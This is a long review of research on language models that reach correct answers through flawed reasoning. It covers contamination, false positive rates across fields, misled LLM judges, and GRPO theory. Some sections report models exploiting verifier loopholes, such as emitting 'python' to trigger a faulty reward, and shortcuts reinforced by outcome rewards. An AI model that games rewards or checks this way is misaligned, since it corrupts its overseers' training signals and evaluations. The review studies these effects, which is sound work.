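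In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model reproduced 0% and answered 2% correctly. It could also complete 42% of AMC problems and 20% of AIME 2024 problems. The team found similar results for Qwen3, the family that Mang and colleagues used. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise reports a contamination score of 45.9% on MATH for Qwen3-4B, compared with about 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B.

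However, a model that has memorized a problem does not necessarily produce flawed reasoning. In an example from Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B is given the first 40% of a question, completes the rest, and then writes a full solution with the correct answer. To produce a miracle step, the model would have to remember the answer but not the derivation.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, found a way to separate memory from unwritten calculation. They asked for direct answers to the original problems and to copies with new wording and new numbers but the same logic. A remembered answer is no help with the copies, while an ability to calculate should work equally well on both. These are the shares of direct answers that were correct:

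| Model | Problems | Original | Renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH problems from its training data | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K, published after its training | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | MATH-500 | 29.4% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 38.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | MATH-500 | 39.6% | 37.6% |

Memory clearly helps on problems a model has seen. For Qwen3, the difference in accuracy is too small to be convincing, but the model gave the correct answers a higher probability on the original problems, about 0.28 per token against 0.19. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.1 showed no clear sign of contamination.

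Even so, Qwen3 kept most of its accuracy on direct answers when the numbers changed. It still answered 26% of the renumbered problems correctly, so exact recall can explain only a small part of its success on the originals. The rest could come from unwritten calculation, good guesses, or what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension, a learned familiarity with a type of question that does not depend on its exact wording. If the same is true of the model that Mang and colleagues tested, their probe overestimates how much it has memorized.

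Models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning on problems they cannot have memorized. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) searched for clearly illogical steps in solutions that reached correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. They repeated the search on the 2024 exam, which appeared after the models' training data ended. Their automated check flagged 17 cases on that exam, and manual review confirmed 14.

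In one example, the task is to find every n for which some positive integers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only n = 1 works. This answer is correct, but the model had shown nothing about larger values of n. The error is closer to inductive overgeneralization than to a miracle step, so memory could still be an important cause of miracle steps.

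### An experiment that could settle the question

Mang and colleagues describe the link between miracle steps and memory as correlational. Causal evidence would require changing what a model remembers and checking whether its flawed solutions change too.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, did something close to this. They studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B whose MATH-500 score had risen after training with rewards unrelated to sound reasoning. They could strengthen or suppress the gains from contamination by scaling the activity of particular neurons up or down. This shows that recall can cause correct answers but leaves open whether suppressing recall would also remove miracle steps.

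A more direct experiment would randomly split new problems into two halves. Researchers would add the questions and answers from one half to a model's training data, without solutions, and then train the model with an outcome reward. Annotators would mark the model's solutions to problems from both halves without knowing which half each problem came from. If memory causes miracle steps, they should be more common in the exposed half, while flaws such as neglected preconditions should differ much less between the halves. The comparison should count miracle steps per attempt, because exposure would also increase the number of correct answers.

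Researchers could also slightly change the meaning of each question and check whether the model still gives the old answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses such edits to distinguish recalling an answer from reasoning without writing the steps down.

Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Lan and colleagues split Omni-MATH into two halves and trained Qwen2.5-Math on paraphrases of one half, first with worked examples and then with GRPO. Using a probe, they found clear signs that the model had memorized that half and little or no sign that it had memorized the other. But the training data included solutions, which could have taught the model the derivation along with the answer, and the team did not grade the model's reasoning. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes pretraining on data that included answers to questions from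 seven benchmarks. When the data repeated these answers 144 times, the effect on accuracy was still detectable after much further training.

### Stronger models on a selected set of problems

Mang and colleagues also tested whether stronger models produce false positives on problems that had defeated their small model. They collected 32 questions that it had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only ever through flawed reasoning. Four leading models of September 2025 then attempted each question once, and annotators marked the solutions:

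| Model | False positives among correct answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

The selected problems tend to have a tempting shortcut and be hard to solve properly, so false positive rates on ordinary problems would probably be lower. The samples are also small, and 4 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 31%. GPT-5 gave sound solutions to 25 questions for which the small model had found none.

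The flaws also differ in seriousness. One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. For positive numbers, p + q is at least 2√(pq), with equality only when p = q. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only when a = ½ and b = 1, so there is exactly one pair. Claude found this pair by trial, reported a few failed alternatives and claimed that no others exist without proving it, although that proof is the main part of the argument. GPT-5's flaw was that it simplified without considering that a denominator could be zero.

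Another question uses a triangle of numbers with a 1 at each end of every row. Each number inside the triangle is 1 more than the sum of the two above it, and the task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini and Claude found that a quantity they had defined, apparently this last digit, is the same for rows 1 and 21. They then concluded without proof that the pattern repeats. The pattern does repeat, because the sum of row n is twice the previous row's sum plus n − 2. The last digit of each sum therefore depends only on the last digit of the previous sum and the last digit of n. Rows 1 and 21 have the same last digit in both their sums and their row numbers, so the last digits of the sums repeat every 20 rows.

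## Flawed reasoning behind correct answers in physics, medicine and reading tasks

Models also give correct answers with flawed reasoning in physics, medicine, reading comprehension and questions about images. The rates are harder to compare in these tasks than in mathematics, because a flaw can be a false equation, a misread scan or a true statement that isn't in the supplied documents.

### Physics

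*The Answer Is Not the Argument* takes its questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions, many of which current models still get wrong. The team kept physics questions that have an exact answer, need no image and test more than recall. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79 questions once, in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions.

Markers looked for the first step with a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They did not penalize a model for trying an approach and dropping it.

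Physicists marked 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 marked all 237, and GPT-5.5 challenged its verdicts. Claude then saw GPT-5.5's independent marking and gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of cases, but when both named a faulty step, they chose the same one about half the time.

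Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. The paper reports this rate only for the three models combined. The markers knew the correct answers, which the team admits could have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reached them.

The team sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution:

- Eight were in an approach the model was only exploring, or in a claim it later corrected.
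- Seven were in side remarks that the answer did not need.
- Seven were slips in calculation or algebra that left the answer unchanged. In one solution, the same wrong factor of 1 or −1 appeared in both halves of a formula and cancelled.
- Two left the solution with no valid argument for its answer.

The false positive rate is 1.3% if only the two solutions without a valid argument are counted, and 5.8% if the seven slips are included. But some of the 130 solutions that passed might have failed under the strictest rules used in mathematics, which also reject missing derivations.

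One of the two failed arguments concerns a mute, a small weight that a violinist attaches to the bridge. The question was which group of numbers in a model of the violin would change, and whether the last number in the group would go up or down. The language model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude of a vibration decreases. The last number was actually a frequency, but the added weight lowers that too, so the answer was correct.

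The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model claimed that every value except zero occurs twice, but the two values it treated as identical are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so with zero they still give the correct count of three.

### Faulty answer keys and misled judges

The team also found that 16 of the 99 exam questions they reviewed closely had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the answers for the 14 of these questions that stayed in the study. In outcome training, a wrong reference answer would penalize sound solutions and reward any model that happened to make the same mistake.

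A wrong answer key can also mislead an LLM judge checking the reasoning. The team had eight models look for errors in the 237 solutions, with and without the correct answer. Seeing the correct answer raised the share of solutions with wrong answers that the judges flagged by 30 percentage points. It didn't help with the 24 flawed solutions that had correct answers. The judges flagged about 52% of these when they weren't shown the answer and 44% when they were, a drop that could be due to chance.

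The team then gave seven of the judges a false answer key that matched each solution's wrong answer. The share of flawed solutions that these judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. In 55% of the cases where a judge had found the exact faulty step without a key, it passed the solution when given the false one. High agreement between a judge and an answer key is therefore weak evidence that the judge can assess an argument.

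### Reading tasks

In reading tasks, markers can compare each step with a supplied text. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) count a step as supported if every claim in it appears in the documents or follows logically from them. They call this "context faithfulness" and distinguish it from whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. A true step can still be unsupported, because the models were told to use only the documents.

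The questions come from four existing datasets. Two require a model to connect facts from several Wikipedia passages, and two contain logic questions from graduate admissions and civil service exams. Ten models answered them, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Four trained annotators, working in pairs, marked 2,044 steps from 437 traces, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

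Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This percentage is a share of flawed traces, not a false positive rate. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of fully supported traces with correct answers, which the paper does not report. The sample is also unrepresentative, because the team made the test difficult by choosing traces on which three LLM judges had disagreed.

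Pham and colleagues describe two ways a flawed trace can still reach a correct answer. In one, the model fills a gap with outside knowledge. For example, Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorovic's team has its headquarters. The passages link Majstorovic to the club IF Brommapojkarna but do not directly state where it is based. The model added that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The annotators marked that step as unsupported. This error seems minor, since one passage calls another club Brommapojkarna's "Stockholm rival", so a careful reader could have worked out the city.

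The other way a flawed trace can reach a correct answer is through self-correction. In a logic question, a principle defines fraud as selling an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. Wilton sells a bicycle while "knowing very little about its condition" and assures the buyer that it works, but the brakes turn out to be defective. Qwen3-8B first wrote that this fits the definition of fraud. It corrected this in the next step, writing that Wilton did not know about the brakes, and then chose the correct option. The early mistake remains in the trace, but the final argument does not depend on it. Corrected errors like this also make up part of the physics total.

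Relying on outside knowledge is a more serious problem when the model is guessing. In another trace, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B needed to know where the film director Mario Bava died. It acknowledged that the documents did not say, then worked backwards from what the question seemed to need. It chose Rome because Bava's film was Italian and the only Polish embassy the documents mentioned was in Rome.

### Medicine

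The clearest medical false positive rate is for an older model, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each quiz, the model had to write three separate sections, describing the image, recalling relevant medical knowledge and reasoning to one of five possible answers. Nine physicians, each working in one specialty, marked the sections using the journal's official explanations.

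GPT-4V chose the correct answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians working without reference material. But 35.5% of its correct answers had a flaw in at least one section. The physicians found errors in 27.2% of the image descriptions behind correct answers, 12.4% of the reasoning sections and 8.9% of the knowledge sections. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

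Some of these flaws may be small, since the guidelines included a "partially correct" grade for answers that missed minor details. When more physicians graded the 34 general internal medicine cases, they agreed only moderately on the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Across specialties, physicians who answered more of the quizzes correctly also tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations. If this reflects their skill at spotting errors, those who scored lower probably missed some.

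Studies of newer models often do not examine the reasoning behind correct answers. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination, but a physician and a medical student reviewed only the incorrect responses. In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (2026), a reviewer asks whether DeepSeek-R1's correct diagnoses came with correct reasoning. The researchers call this an excellent point but treat it as outside the scope of their study.

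*Punching Above Its Weight*, a 2025 comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on questions about pancreatic cancer, scored both accuracy and reasoning. Both models had a median accuracy score of 5, with no significant difference between them, but 75% of DeepSeek-R1's responses received full marks for reasoning, against 5% of o1's. Models with similar accuracy can evidently give very different explanations, though this doesn't show that 95% of o1's explanations were unsound. Its responses were less than half as long as DeepSeek-R1's, and the raters could not have marked its full reasoning because OpenAI hides o1's trace.

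### Questions about images

Misreading the image was GPT-4V's most common flaw, and newer vision models also misread images. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models, seven of which accept images. They compared "thinking" models, which write long traces, with "instruct" models, which mostly write shorter ones. GPT-4o labelled each trace after seeing the question, the correct answer and the model's full output.

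One label, "lucky guess", applies when the answer is correct but the reasoning is invalid or irrelevant. Despite the name, it does not establish that the model guessed, and it is close to the definition of a false positive. The paper gives lucky guesses as a share of all responses. Dividing by accuracy gives their approximate share of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Task | Thinking models | Instruct models |
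|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | Puzzles with images | 41% | 17% |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 15% | 41% |
| MMMU | Subject knowledge with images | 19% | 35% |
| LogiQA2 | Logic, text only | 8% | 20% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics, text only | 10% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Subject knowledge, text only | 13% | 5% |

The thinking models have a higher rate of flawed reasoning on three benchmarks and a lower rate on the other three, so long traces do not consistently reduce it. Rates are mostly higher on the image tasks than on the text tasks.

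A separate label marks traces whose claims about the image are accurate. Traces with this label reached the correct answer 87.8% of the time, and traces without it 26.9% of the time. From the paper's counts, about 29% of correct answers on image tasks came from traces without the label, though some of those traces may have made no claims about the image. Merely mentioning details of the image was not associated with higher accuracy. Thinking models ignored the image less often than instruct models (36.0% against 47.4%) but more often described things that were not there (24.7% against 18.0%).

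Lucky guesses also tended to be worded too confidently. On image tasks, GPT-4o judged the expressed confidence appropriate in 7.6% of lucky guesses, compared with 94.7% of sound traces. However, GPT-4o also labelled the reasoning, and finding it flawed could have made the model more likely to label the confidence inappropriate. Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of other models and checked some by hand, but both checks covered only text tasks. The rates for images are therefore less certain than the physicians' marks for GPT-4V.

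### Steps, guesses and consequences

Studies in these fields divide and grade reasoning differently. The physics models were instructed to perform one logical operation per step, while Jin and colleagues marked whole sections, each of which might contain many claims. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) breaks a medical step into individual factual claims and marks the step as an error if any claim is incorrect or unsupported by established knowledge. It does not count a valid inference from an earlier false premise as a new error. *Evaluation of Chatbot Responses to Text-Based Multiple-Choice Questions*, a study of dentistry questions, marks a rationale down if it is incomplete, so it could penalize a brief, accurate explanation that would pass the PULSE test.

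Tentative ideas are hard to grade in any field. They caused the most disagreement in a pilot for the physics study. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes an LLM judge that gave too high a score because it treated a tentative line of reasoning as correct and missed that the model later rejected it.

The chance of guessing correctly also varies by task. Random guessing on the medical picture quizzes is right 20% of the time, and clues in the text can raise the odds much higher. In the 2024 study *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, GPT-4V correctly answered 76 of 98 clinical image questions from the text alone, and adding the images did not improve its accuracy. A model can therefore misread a scan and still choose the right diagnosis from the patient's history. The physics study used exact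 answers to make guessing harder, but the violin question still left a choice between "up" and "down".

How much a flawed explanation matters depends on how the reader uses it. A student who only needs the count of values below 14 is not harmed by the false claim about identical pairs. With a cut-off of 11.8, though, the correct count would be two, which a spectrum made of zero and identical pairs could never give. In a reading task, an unsupported step could lead someone to cite a document for a fact it does not contain.

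A medical error such as a missed drug contraindication or allergy check can harm patients (*MedPRMBench*, 2026). A correct diagnosis does not remove that risk if a doctor also relies on the model's explanation to choose a treatment. Poor explanations can also lead doctors to reject good advice. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that models often diagnosed complex cases correctly without giving adequate reasons, and that physicians were often sceptical because they could not see how the evidence led to the conclusion.

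### Which models had outcome training

Few of these results can be tied to outcome rewards. DeepSeek-R1's developers have described how they rewarded it for correct answers, but *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* notes that o1's training remains largely undisclosed. The physics study does not describe how its three models were trained. GPT-4V came out before OpenAI's first reasoning models, and the study by Jin and colleagues does not link the model's flaws to outcome rewards.

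Comparing the thinking and instruct models does not isolate the effect of outcome training either, because both versions in the OLMo-3 family go through a later RLVR stage.

Pham and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they trained models themselves. They used GRPO on three sizes of Qwen3, with a reward for how closely the words of the final answer matched the reference answer. In another version, they added a process reward equal to the share of steps that a small trained model considered supported. Two LLM judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, then scored how well the documents supported the steps:

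| Qwen3 size | Before training (Qwen / Gemma judge) | Answer reward only | Answer and process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model's answers improved sharply while its steps became less well supported. On the Wikipedia questions, its answer score rose from 17.7 to 39.1. Support for the steps fell less in the largest model and rose slightly in the middle one. The paper gives one result per setting, so the small changes could be noise. The gains from the process reward are also somewhat uncertain, because the Qwen judge had helped label the step scorer's training data. The scores cover traces with both right and wrong answers, so they do not show whether false positives became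 more common.

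## What theory predicts when only the answer is rewarded

When Pham and colleagues rewarded only final answers, the steps of their smallest model became less well supported, while those of the next larger model improved slightly. The theory of GRPO allows for both results. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, GRPO makes sound reasoning more common even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The result can fail when those assumptions don't hold.

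### Why sound reasoning should grow

In symbols, the GRPO advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every reward is 0 or 1, μ is also the share of correct answers, and σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Each correct rollout then has an advantage of √((1 − μ)/μ), and each wrong one has −√(μ/(1 − μ)).

Let p be the probability that a rollout's reasoning is sound. Sound reasoning reaches the correct answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning does so with probability β. In a large group, the average reward is

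μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Sound rollouts earn α on average, so their average advantage is (α − μ)/σ. For flawed rollouts it is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting the formula for μ gives:

- Sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- Flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first value is positive and the second is negative. Training then makes sound reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely, so p rises.

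Suppose that p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. Out of 100 rollouts:

| Reasoning | Rollouts | Correct (+1.18 each) | Wrong (−0.85 each) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 18 | 2 | +0.97 |
| Flawed | 80 | 24 | 56 | −0.24 |

Of the 42 correct answers, 24 (57%) come from flawed reasoning. GRPO makes each of those 24 rollouts more likely, by as much as it does each correct rollout with sound reasoning. But it also makes the 56 flawed rollouts with wrong answers less likely, and this has a larger total effect. Reasoning can therefore still improve when the false positive rate is high at the start of training.

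The effect is weak when sound reasoning is very rare. If p is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the average advantage of flawed reasoning is only −0.01. About 85% of groups of 16 would contain no sound rollout, and in those groups GRPO can only favour flawed rollouts that happen to reach the correct answer over those that don't.

The theorem also doesn't directly predict the false positive rate. Suppose that training raises p from 0.2 to 0.3, but flawed reasoning also gets better at reaching the answer, raising β from 0.3 to 0.8. The false positive rate then rises from 57% to 67%, even though sound reasoning is more common. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training removes false beliefs and spurious associations, but they don't prove that it will. They also note that the theorem covers only the optimization process and doesn't guarantee that better reasoning will carry over to new questions.

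### Shortcuts that beat the average

The condition that α exceeds β usually holds. The steps of a sound trace justify its answer, so α falls below 1 only if the model miscopies its result, formats it incorrectly, or is graded against a wrong answer key. A wrong key, like those in the physics study, can reverse the theorem's prediction, because sound reasoning then earns no reward while flawed reasoning sometimes does.

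A more general weakness is that the theorem treats all flawed reasoning as one category. Suppose that 20 of the 80 flawed rollouts in the example use a shortcut that works 75% of the time:

| Reasoning | Rollouts | Correct | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 18 | +0.97 |
| Shortcut | 20 | 15 | +0.67 |
| Other flawed reasoning | 60 | 9 | −0.55 |

Flawed reasoning overall still has an average advantage of −0.24, as the theorem predicts. But the shortcut succeeds more often than the group average of 42%, so training now reinforces it.

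If sound reasoning keeps spreading, the group average will eventually pass 75%, and GRPO will start to suppress the shortcut. But GRPO will never suppress a shortcut that always works, as some of the flaws in the taxonomy by Mang and colleagues do. For example, a model that never checks whether x is positive loses no reward on problems where x has to be positive.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning when a model's existing biases lead to correct answers. They suspect this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between languages, though they don't test the idea.

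*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers used GRPO to train one model in a clean environment and others in environments where the data or the verifier had a loophole. They continued training until the models trained with a loophole earned more reward than the clean model. By then, those models had learned to exploit the loophole and had lost reasoning ability.

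*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models many approaches competing to answer each question. An approach spreads if it earns more reward than average and declines if it earns less, as a trait does under natural selection. An approach that the language model never tries cannot spread. When several approaches are equally successful, the equations predict that the one most common at the start will crowd out the others.

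Rewarding only the answer could favour a shortcut even when sound reasoning is more common overall. Suppose a model uses each of four sound methods in 10% of rollouts and a shortcut in 20%. If all five always give the correct answer, the shortcut is the most common single approach, so training should make it dominant.

That prediction is fragile because it depends on how finely one divides the approaches. The network also uses the same parameters for all of them, so reinforcing one sound method may strengthen the others. In Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO with a penalty on large changes, equally successful approaches keep their relative shares. Under either equation, though, the reward gives a sound method no advantage over a shortcut that always works.

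### When every answer is correct

A model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout reaches the correct answer, so training on that group can't correct any flawed reasoning in it. If the model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain no wrong answer. Wen and colleagues still found flawed reasoning on training questions that their model almost always answered correctly.

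One possible remedy is to score the reasoning steps only when the outcome rewards are uninformative, as Agrawal and colleagues do in VeriGate, though they are mainly concerned with hard questions on which every attempt fails.

### Lucky guesses

A rare correct answer gets a large advantage even if it was a guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) calls the part of the training signal that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage". It gives the probability of a correct answer as r + (1 − r)g, where r is the probability of reaching the answer through reasoning and g is the probability of reaching it some other way.

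If a model reasons its way to the right answer on 10% of attempts at a four-option question (r = 0.1) and guesses at random on the rest (g = 0.25), it answers correctly 32.5% of the time. Reasoning accounts for only 31% of those correct answers.

A rare correct answer gets a large advantage, but this does not by itself favour guessing. If a model always guesses at random among four options, a quarter of its rollouts have an advantage of +1.73 and the rest have −0.58, so the average is zero. Once some rollouts use sound reasoning, the average advantage for guesses becomes negative. Random guessing therefore mostly adds noise. A repeatable rule that finds the answer more often than chance is a bigger problem because training can reinforce it.

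Blind guessing is also less effective on open-ended mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that 56% of the problems in the MATH training set have answers from a limited range, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10, but a model that always answered 2 would be right only 2.7% of the time. They also report a score of 20.6% for guessing at random from the ten most common answers. That figure appears to be the share of problems whose answer is one of those ten. If so, a random pick would be right about 2% of the time.

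The team then changed GRPO so that every correct rollout gets the same advantage, no matter how rare correct answers are in its group. With this change, a small Qwen model scored higher than with ordinary GRPO on AQuA, a multiple-choice test (35.4% vs. 29.5%), but lower on MATH-500 (53.6% vs. 56.6%). These scores measure only whether answers are correct, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

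### What makes a multiple-choice question easy to exploit

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, break β down further for questions with n options:

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the correct option for some other reason when its reasoning is flawed. For example, the model may be able to rule out implausible wrong options without solving the problem.

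Adding options reduces only the second term. If λ is 0.5, β is 0.45 with ten options and an s of 0.8, but 0.35 with two options and an s of 0.2. One tempting wrong option can therefore prevent more undeserved rewards than nine implausible ones.

The team tested this on MMLU-Pro, a collection of questions from many subjects. They kept about 9,400 questions with ten options and made versions with fewer options by removing wrong ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on each version.

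Matching the number of answer options in training to the number in the test mattered more than adding options to make guesses less likely to succeed. On the ten-option test, Llama scored 58.6% after training with ten options and 52.4% after training with two. On the two-option test, it scored 77.0% after training with ten options and 80.3% after training with two. Qwen2 showed the same pattern.

To study the quality of the wrong options, the researchers kept the correct option and just one wrong one. They measured how tempting each wrong option was by sampling eight answers from the model and counting how often it chose that option. These are the scores on the ten-option test:

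| Wrong option kept for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Least tempting | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Most tempting | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine wrong options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

A random guess is right half the time in each of the first three rows, so guessing odds can't explain the differences between them. Using the least tempting wrong option clearly hurt performance, especially for Qwen2, while using the most tempting one was only slightly better than using a random one. With the least tempting options, the models also wrote shorter responses and soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, so those questions gave GRPO no training signal.

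These scores again measure only answers, but Guo and colleagues also checked some of the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled the responses and people verified the labels. Going from two options to ten cut the share of responses with a correct answer and flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5%. Replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones written by a language model cut it from 26% to 11%. These percentages appear to be shares of all responses, so they aren't false positive rates. The results show that adding options or making the wrong ones more tempting reduces undeserved rewards, but not that training with those options makes a model's later reasoning sounder.

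A tempting option generated as a wrong answer may actually be right. When the team generated new options for 5,000 medical questions, this happened at least once for 222 of them. In one case the correct answer was vitamin B1 and the new option was thiamine, another name for it. The team used a language model to filter out such cases, but any it missed would penalize sound reasoning and lower α.

### Random errors and repeatable errors

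We can treat an answer key as an unreliable test of whether reasoning is sound. It accepts sound reasoning with probability α and flawed reasoning with probability β, so research on unreliable verifiers can help predict the effects of training.

Rad and colleagues study verifiers that make random mistakes. They define J as the share of good solutions that the verifier accepts minus the share of bad solutions that it accepts, so J plays the same role as α − β. Their equations predict that good solutions take over if J is positive and bad ones take over if it is negative. Errors that leave J positive only slow training. At J = 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

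This result is reassuring only if the errors are random, because a model cannot learn to trigger random errors. It can learn a shortcut that works on every problem of a certain type.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true answer. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy, in line with the theory.

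Repeatable errors by the verifier could do lasting damage. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its responses with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

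The researchers explain the difference by a pattern's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses with that pattern would have under a perfect verifier. When a common pattern has a negative conditional advantage, accuracy tends to collapse because the faulty reward reinforces a pattern associated with wrong answers. Accuracy tends to level off instead if the conditional advantage is positive.

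The verifier's error rate at the start of training predicted the models' final accuracy poorly. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the true one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, so almost every rollout earned a reward and learning stalled. The team then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. This verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up less accurate.

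Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to restore most of the lost progress in the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept the rewarded pattern and combined it with correct reasoning.

Unlike an accurate answer key, these verifiers accepted wrong answers, so the experiments don't imply that ordinary outcome training will make accuracy collapse. The runs that levelled off are more like ordinary outcome training. A model can earn nearly the maximum reward with a mixture of sound reasoning and reliable shortcuts, and after that the reward does little to improve the model further.

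### Step rewards that add up to the outcome

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a task with H steps, each of which has a true reward. Process data include the reward for every step, while outcome data include only the total. They prove that learning from totals does not require vastly more data than learning from individual steps, which might seem to make process rewards unnecessary.

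The method finds a set of step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then uses them as if someone had marked each step. For any strategy, the error in its predicted total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

N is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the strategy, and is the largest ratio between how often the strategy takes a given action in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts do.

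Surprisingly, C compares individual steps. Comparing whole sequences of steps can give a number that grows exponentially with H, which had made outcome data look much less useful. In a language model, however, the situation at each token includes all the text written so far. Two attempts are in the same situation only if their text so far is identical, so the step-by-step comparison becomes a comparison of whole sequences again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a related training method.

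Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only the total reward, which is the sum of the step rewards, and not the soundness of the reasoning. In the volume problem, the sound derivation and the one with the false area both receive a total of 1, so they are equally good under the theorem. A marker who deducts points for the false area is using a different total.

The paper's second main result has the same limitation. It proves that developers can score each step by how much it changes the expected final reward, and that training a model on those scores still optimizes the final reward. But a step can raise the expected reward without being valid. If a model abandons a failed derivation and writes down a correct answer it memorized, that step would receive a high score.

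## Whether reasoning becomes sounder or less sound during training

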